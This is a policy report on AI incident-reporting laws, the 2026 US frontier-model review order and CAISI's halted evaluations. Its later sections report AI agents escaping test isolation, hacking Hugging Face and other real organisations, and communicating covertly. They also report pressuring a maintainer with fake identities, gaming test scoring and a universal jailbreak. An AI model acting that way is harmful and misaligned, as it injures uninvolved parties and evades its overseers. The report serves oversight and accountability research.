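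OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which told state agencies to advise on widening the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include expanding incident reporting and letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

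In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not cover the hypothetical case, in which nobody was hurt. The bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, and that requirement probably would cover the case. The Legislature can take up the bill in January 2027.

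GovAI would go further and require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Any of these changes would give officials more reports, but the public would see only larger totals unless legislators also changed the records exemption or the yearly summary.

### Should the reports be confidential?

A report filed within days may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. In the hypothetical case, it would name a company with a poorly defended server and explain how a model got in. The reporting company's lawyers would also write less if they expected competitors and plaintiffs to read the report. They could easily omit details on a form that requires a short statement, since Cruise left the worst part of its crash out of a report on a longer form.

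The evidence from aviation, however, supports combining confidentiality with protecting people from penalties. SB 53 gives companies confidentiality and penalises large developers that fail to report, but it offers no protection to those that report candidly. GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would reward early and frank reports with some protection from liability.

Publishing details of a flaw is less dangerous once the developer has fixed it. That is a good reason to delay publication or remove the technical details, but SB 53's exemption covers the whole report and has no end date. A supplier's name might deserve protection for years, but disclosing in 2029 that a model had escaped from a test in 2027 would probably put no one at risk.

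Yearly summaries are a poor substitute. A summary may describe models that hardly anyone still uses by the time it appears. Totals also hide patterns. Four companies with one incident each produce the same total as one company that failed four times in the same way, although the second case is much more worrying. The office may also have to remove the month, the cause and the type of model to keep readers from identifying the company.

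SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention other developers. A California official who received a report of a flaw from one AI company would have no clear way under the act to pass it to others. Those companies could remain unaware of the flaw, just as TWA's pilots never received United's warning about Dulles.

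Officials can still learn from the reports they receive, which was much of the reason for requiring them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the act as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It lists decisions California still has to make, including how to triage information about incidents. Even a nearly empty summary could be useful as evidence. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026. If the first yearly report counts none, that will be good evidence that the reporting threshold is too high, but very little evidence of how safe the models are.

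GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the firms that those companies' agents had breached, and government evaluators. So far, people have not learned of incidents through the reporting laws.

### Federal efforts to override the state laws

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws, but by December 2026 it had not overridden the California or New York laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review notes. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but could not repeal them, and New York finalised its law three months later.

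The more serious threat is a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would set up a federal framework and override state and local laws "specifically regulating AI-model development" for three years after enactment. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, and a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If it passed in that form, courts would probably have to decide whether requiring developers to report incidents counts as regulating model development. The act seems most likely to override that requirement for incidents during training or testing, to which California wants to extend it.

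SB 53 also has provisions that would let reports bypass California without a new act of Congress. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. Several developers now have testing agreements with CAISI. A confidentiality clause in one of them might create such a conflict, if the agreement counts as a contract and the clause forbids reporting to the state.

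The emergency office may also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option complies with SB 53 by meeting the federal standard, even if that standard doesn't require it to send anything to California. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk.

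The federal government has started building a reporting process that might one day qualify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October 2026, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

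If California accepted the finished federal process as equivalent, developers could send their reports to the federal government alone. California's annual summary covers only incidents that the state office has reviewed, so it would omit those reports, and the public would depend on what the federal government chose to release.

### The laws compared

The last row gives the result for the invented case of the copied customer records.

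| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: models with systemic risk (Article 55) | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | Serious incidents; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
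| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of the models | Providers of the systems |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
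| Confidentiality | Exempt from records requests | The state may withhold trade secrets and records that could endanger someone | Article 78 | Article 78 |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised summary, the first due from 1 January 2027 | Annual reports from the office | No duty to publish reports or totals | No duty to publish reports or totals |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In practice, 2 December 2027 or later |
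| The copied records | No report, unless the model dangerously deceived its developer | Probably the same as California | Probably a report within five days | No report |

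## The US order of June 2026 and the halt to published evaluations

In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration, which had shown little interest in AI safety measures, began planning a government review of such models. By mid-June the president had signed an order setting up the review, and officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

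### Executive Order 14409

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office headed by Sean Cairncross, was involved early in the planning. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), it met technology companies and trade groups in late April and discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. A draft order in May would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed it hours before the White House was due to announce the signing. On 2 June he signed a version with a much shorter window.

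Section 3(a) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up "a classified benchmarking process" within 60 days. They must use it to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it notable that an intelligence agency has the final word rather than a civilian body like NIST. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is consulted on the design of the process but is not on the list of those the NSA director must consult about coverage.

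The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, doubts that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can do its share. The agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. The threshold also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, also within 60 days. A developer can use it to ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government early access for "up to 30 days", and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that may use the model before its general release.

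Review under the order is voluntary for developers and lasts at most 30 days. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The review period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public can use it. The order sets no waiting period for a company that skips the partners and releases straight to everyone. People often wrongly describe this as a mandatory 30-day review before a model goes on sale.

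The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the gaps this could leave. Major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might define "covered" too narrowly, or the window might be too short for testers to find the risks.

The order doesn't require anyone to publish results, but it provides for sharing the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It doesn't mention CAISI.

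### The export-control directive of 12 June

Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, so agencies keep their other legal powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic, which had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

The fullest account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in its lawsuit over the review's unpublished rules. It alleges that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. The newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the directive restricted both models to US citizens and that Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 altogether.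 Government agencies then allowed a limited group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, but did not publish the partners' names or how the agencies had chosen them. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

A complaint is one side's account, but the Congressional Research Service also refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model, and suggests that Congress look at how this affects companies' compliance. The review is still legally voluntary, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer will remember how quickly the government took a competitor's product off the market.

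### GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) of the order calls for a cybersecurity clearinghouse, run by the Treasury with other agencies and open to companies that want to join. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, check reported flaws, and release the most urgent patches first. It was due by 2 July, and the White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July.

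According to Protect Democracy, the White House press release said GOLD EAGLE had already begun to take in reports of flaws, but it did not name any participating companies or give the terms of participation or a legal basis. Companies' willingness to share information appears to depend on a 2015 law that shields them from liability for sharing it. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and when the programme started they were due to expire again on 30 September. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

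GOLD EAGLE collects reports about software flaws. Protect Democracy complains that outsiders cannot find out, among other things, whether GOLD EAGLE also takes reports of misbehaving AI models, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which names Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was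 already doing.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes them as "multiple people familiar with the matter". Nobody has published the instruction. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Her comment neither confirmed nor denied the story.

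The accounts also differ on how long the halt was meant to last. Gizmodo describes a pause while agencies carried out the order, and Hsiao describes a direction to stop. If it was a pause, CAISI might have expected to resume in August, because the order's last deadlines were on August 1.

Ted Budd, a North Carolina senator from the president's own Republican Party, objected to the halt in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He accepted that foreign states might steal American technology or sabotage AI systems, and he praised the NSA's expertise. But he asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His letter cites the Journal,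 so it does not independently confirm the halt.

### What CAISI published afterwards

Three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model. It is unknown whether the letter had any influence. NIST lists five relevant publications between the halt and early December.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) |
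| 23 July, updated 12 August | Joint study with UK AISI of Kimi K3's hacking ability | Moonshot AI (China) |
| Late August or after | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) |
| Autumn, before 24 November | Guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents in training and evaluation | None |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | None |

NIST's list gives no date for the GLM-5.3 assessment, but its summary mentions the release of the model's weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and withheld the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

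The first of these reports was as detailed as CAISI's earlier work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has 21 pages, including appendices on methods. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Overall, the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. At hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI (2026) also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, though anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

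UK AISI also found, in separate tests, that GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6 in hacking (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Readers could compare the two results because both governments had published theirs.

The joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before the company was due to release the weights. The model had ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome.

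The strongest American models did far better. They reached step 28.5 on average in the network attack, and "the most cyber-capable models" gained full control in 20 of the 41 browser tasks. In May CAISI had published GPT-5.5's hacking score under the model's name, but by July the text of the joint study gave only an average for the group and did not name the models in it, so a company could not use it to choose between two American models. The halt may explain the change, although no official has confirmed this.

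The last two publications are about methods, so CAISI can evidently still discuss in public how to test a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. An example is how much further a novice gets in planning an attack with a chatbot than with a search engine. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

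This record seems to contradict the Associated Press, which reported on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is too broad, because CAISI had published at least the first two assessments since the halt, and probably the third. Further down, it reports more precisely that Congress asked why the centre no longer released reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. If those systems are American, the two accounts agree, because NIST's list contains no report devoted to an American model after the halt.

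It also contains none for the year and a half before the halt, so the halt appears to have made an existing practice mandatory and made CAISI less likely to resume publishing reports like those of 2024.

### A testing centre closer to the White House

The Associated Press also reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

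An earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026), described a more formal arrangement. It relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. According to a senior Commerce official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. That would explain how Cairncross could give instructions to another department's testing centre in June. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had commented when Reuters published the story.

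By then the centre also had its second new name in 16 months, based on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Lutnick had objected at the first renaming to using national security as a pretext for regulation. A year later, officials reportedly stopped the centre's reports because of national-security concerns.

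CAISI is poorly placed to resist such pressure. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the ABC News story. It also has no permanent director. Collin Burns lasted only days in the job in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but if Cairncross ordered the halt and now supervises the senior evaluators, one official has a say in both the testing and what the public hears about it. Published reports would give outsiders, who otherwise depend on leaks, some chance of noticing if he or anyone else had softened a finding.

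### The arguments for secrecy

A detailed evaluation can help an attacker. The Kimi K3 study shows roughly how far a model gets through a network attack before it fails, and a criminal can learn from it what help the model will need. Reports on safeguards can be even more dangerous. UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past its refusals on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anyone who read the published results knew that such a method existed and might still work. The danger is greater in biology, because a software company can patch a flaw in days but nobody can counter a new pathogen that quickly.

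UK AISI responded by publishing the finding without the method. CAISI went further with Chinese models, disclosing that Kimi K3 would attempt cyberattacks on request days before anyone could download the model and remove any safeguards it had. If officials thought that was safe to publish, it is hard to see why a score for an American model would be too dangerous, since that model stays on its developer's servers behind working safeguards. The American models are more capable, but their developers advertise that themselves.

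Secrecy about capabilities also doesn't last long. In July, UK AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A free Chinese model may be able to do by next summer what a leading American model can do today, and hospitals and banks need to know about those capabilities before then.

There is a good case for withholding working jailbreaks, unfixed flaws and most detail about biological weapons, but it doesn't extend to general scores for models already on sale.

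Officials also have reason to worry that companies will game any published threshold. For example, a company can plan its training to stay below California's computing threshold. If developers knew which hacking score made a model "covered", they could aim just under it or submit a version that did badly on the relevant tests. Developers can also train their models on published test questions.

Keeping the threshold secret from the public does little to stop developers, who are the ones with a reason to game it. The order provides for sharing assessments with them. They can also ask whether each new model is covered, and after a few answers they would have a fair idea of where the threshold is. Test questions can be protected without hiding the results, as CAISI did in May when it kept some of its tasks private and still published the scores. Protect Democracy is asking for the unclassified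 procedures and terms, not the classified benchmarks or the thresholds. Whether to keep those procedures and terms secret is a separate question from how to protect a test.

The strongest argument against publishing evaluations is that companies share more when they trust the government to keep the information confidential. Developers give CAISI unreleased models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the Congressional Research Service expects the new review to bring more probing questions about training data and design. A company that feared its answers would be published could refuse to take part. Fear of publicity may be one reason Anthropic has declined to submit models to UK AISI, which publishes more than CAISI does.

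The reply is that companies have already accepted a good deal of publicity. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face attack, and the outside evaluators it invited published theirs the same day. The government also has more leverage than the word "voluntary" implies, as Anthropic's experience in June showed. And the Congressional Research Service warns that putting sensitive information about many companies' models in one place gives hackers a reason to attack federal systems.

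Developers have a fair claim to confidentiality for unreleased models, trade secrets and candid answers to testers' questions. That claim is much weaker once a model is on sale. The joint reports of 2024 were published only after the models were released, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with both institutes afterwards.

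## How the public learned of the AI incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked real people or companies during testing. No incident-reporting law required any of them to tell the public. They published within days of finding out, but some of the attacks had gone unnoticed for months.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be solving hacking exercises in isolation broke into servers at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

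Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's network prompted its staff to investigate. They linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later, and OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. Such cases had happened months earlier, when Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems without Anthropic noticing.

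OpenAI added to its first post as it learned more. On 28 July it said the models had also used other people's accounts on four more services during the attack, and a few accounts during other evaluations. It published a full technical report on 26 August. Many of the details were public by then, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*.

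The August report also describes the weeks before the attack, which the 21 July post omitted. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet and exchanging messages without permission. On 27 June staff looked into an alert and decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July they discovered agents had taken control of a system in the research network. They shut it down, made some repairs and resumed the evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as a series of signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI may not have pieced the history together by 21 July, but outsiders could learn of it only from OpenAI.

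METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a separate analysis the same day with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

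METR also differed from OpenAI on the models' goal. OpenAI said in its July post that the models had sought the solutions to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, though it also describes agents that focused heavily on the scoring. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so readers could compare two accounts.

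### UK AISI reports its own incident

The second incident happened at UK AISI, a government institute, during a hacking exercise it ran between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

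In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August, with a longer technical report. Before publishing, it told GitHub, where the agents had been active, and worked with the company to notify the users concerned.

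UK AISI openly reported its own mistakes. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, it had set up some tasks incorrectly, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Publishing these mistakes helps other evaluators check for them in their own tests.

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. The institute's technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), reports simulated reruns of the exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

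Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs. This agrees with UK AISI's total of ten, which includes one run with GPT-5.6 Sol. But UK AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither was a disinterested investigator. In August, UK AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope.

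In September Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. It is unclear whether the incident influenced that decision.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to begin searching its own records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

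In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the second, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's online application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

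Some time after 31 August, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. The first search had missed a set of test records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The follow-up also changed the story of the first three incidents in several ways.

- In July, Anthropic said that the model in the most serious case had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. The follow-up adds that it had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
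- In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks they ignored strong evidence to the contrary, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed.
- In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the model that had stopped on its own. When researchers reran that case from various points, the model usually kept attacking.

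The first version got important points wrong or left them incomplete, and each of these flaws made the incidents look milder. Anthropic says its early analysis was weak because it wanted to publish quickly, which is plausible for a report written within a week. It also volunteered the corrections. But anyone who read only the July post would still think the incidents were milder than they were.

The follow-up also reported new results from a simulated version of the malicious-software case, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

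The OECD's incident monitor picked up the case from the press. Its entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, reports break-ins at three organisations between April and July. The entry matches Anthropic's July account and omits the January incident.

### What governments received

The laws in California and the EU do not require officials to publish individual incident reports, so the public has to piece together from other sources who reported what.

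OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI. OpenAI's own report neither confirms nor contradicts this. Its chapter on the initial response names Hugging Face, a software supplier, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, but no government body. California said the attack fell below the threshold in SB 53. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks leaving out such an attack was a mistake.

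Less is known about Anthropic. It wrote in its July post that it had informed its testing partner, the affected organisations and the operators of the software registry where the malicious program had appeared. The post does not mention a report to any government, though Anthropic may have made one. UK AISI is itself part of a government, and neither law treats a British testing institute as a developer with a duty to report.

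An outsider may not be able to answer these questions by requesting the reports, because California exempts them from records requests and the European Commission can refuse to release them. The White House did not begin designing a federal process for developers to report incidents until October.

### How long disclosure took

The table shows the time from the first day of each event to the day the organisation responsible for the test disclosed it. Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers five days before OpenAI did.

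| Incident (2026) | Happened | Found | Disclosed | From event to disclosure | From finding to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | 1 day |
| UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 10 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | After 31 August | At least 7 months | Not known |

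OpenAI looks slower if the delay is measured from late May, when one of its teams first saw agents reaching the internet. By that measure, the public found out after about eight weeks.

In the three cases with known dates, the testers published within a week of discovering the incident, faster than California requires for a confidential report. Most of the longest delays came before discovery, when nobody was looking for incidents. Shorter legal deadlines would have made little difference, because the deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. A requirement to search test records regularly might have helped more.

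OpenAI's announcement did help uncover other incidents. Anthropic had overlooked its own for months, then found three of them within three days of reading about OpenAI's. At least two organisations learned that an AI model had broken into their systems because OpenAI had gone public about an attack on a different company. A confidential report to California or EU officials would probably not have had that effect, since neither law ensures that other developers hear about it.

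It is harder to tell how far companies would volunteer such news without pressure. OpenAI had little choice by 21 July, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. Anthropic's July post is better evidence that a company would volunteer the news, because the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. But Anthropic published it nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, when reporters and customers were likely to ask every developer about similar incidents.

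Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. The victim's own announcement makes that hard to believe in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models attacked, perhaps to protect them, so the public must rely mostly on its account of those attacks.

### The terms for outside investigators

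METR could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access, and OpenAI helped decide what it studied. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company. They had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

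Much else was out of scope:

- the earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

METR therefore did not assess how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings of May and June, which someone trying to hold the company to account would most want to know.

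OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This practice is useful because readers learn whether someone who has seen the full text thinks the gaps matter.

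The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Because there were far too many records to read by hand, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI was generous in some respects. The visit was originally meant to last two days, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI could have refused to provide more, but it invited the team back twice and raised the total to about 1,300. This additional access allowed METR to substantially revise and improve its report.

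METR also admits that its staff knew an overly uncomfortable report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, at least as Anthropic describes it. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic also says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when. Both improve on what OpenAI offered METR in July, but Anthropic chose the criteria and agreed to the access voluntarily, and another developer could decline to adopt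 such criteria or grant such access.

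## The unpublished US review framework and the lawsuit over it, August to December 2026

The White House finished its rules for reviewing frontier models while OpenAI and METR were preparing their public accounts of the Hugging Face attack. It decided not to publish the rules, but showed them to a few companies. Protect Democracy sued for a copy in September, and at the end of October the government replied that every page was exempt from FOIA.

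### What the companies saw

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that the White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework, so observers had expected to read it. The official told Axios that some things may be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

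Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with company staff at the White House. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials told the companies it would not be published, and that the administration would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

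Almost everything the public knows about the contents comes from anonymous people who were briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives these details:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, which means that the developer does not release its weights. It also has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
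- Open models are outside the framework, which also states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not a single office.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release. Protect Democracy interprets the limit on access as applying to the developer's own employees. If that is right, a company would have to restrict its own use of a new model for up to a month, which is a lot to ask in a voluntary scheme.

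*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites people at the same meeting who said officials might add open models later. Some complained that they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others replied that it was meant to change with the technology.

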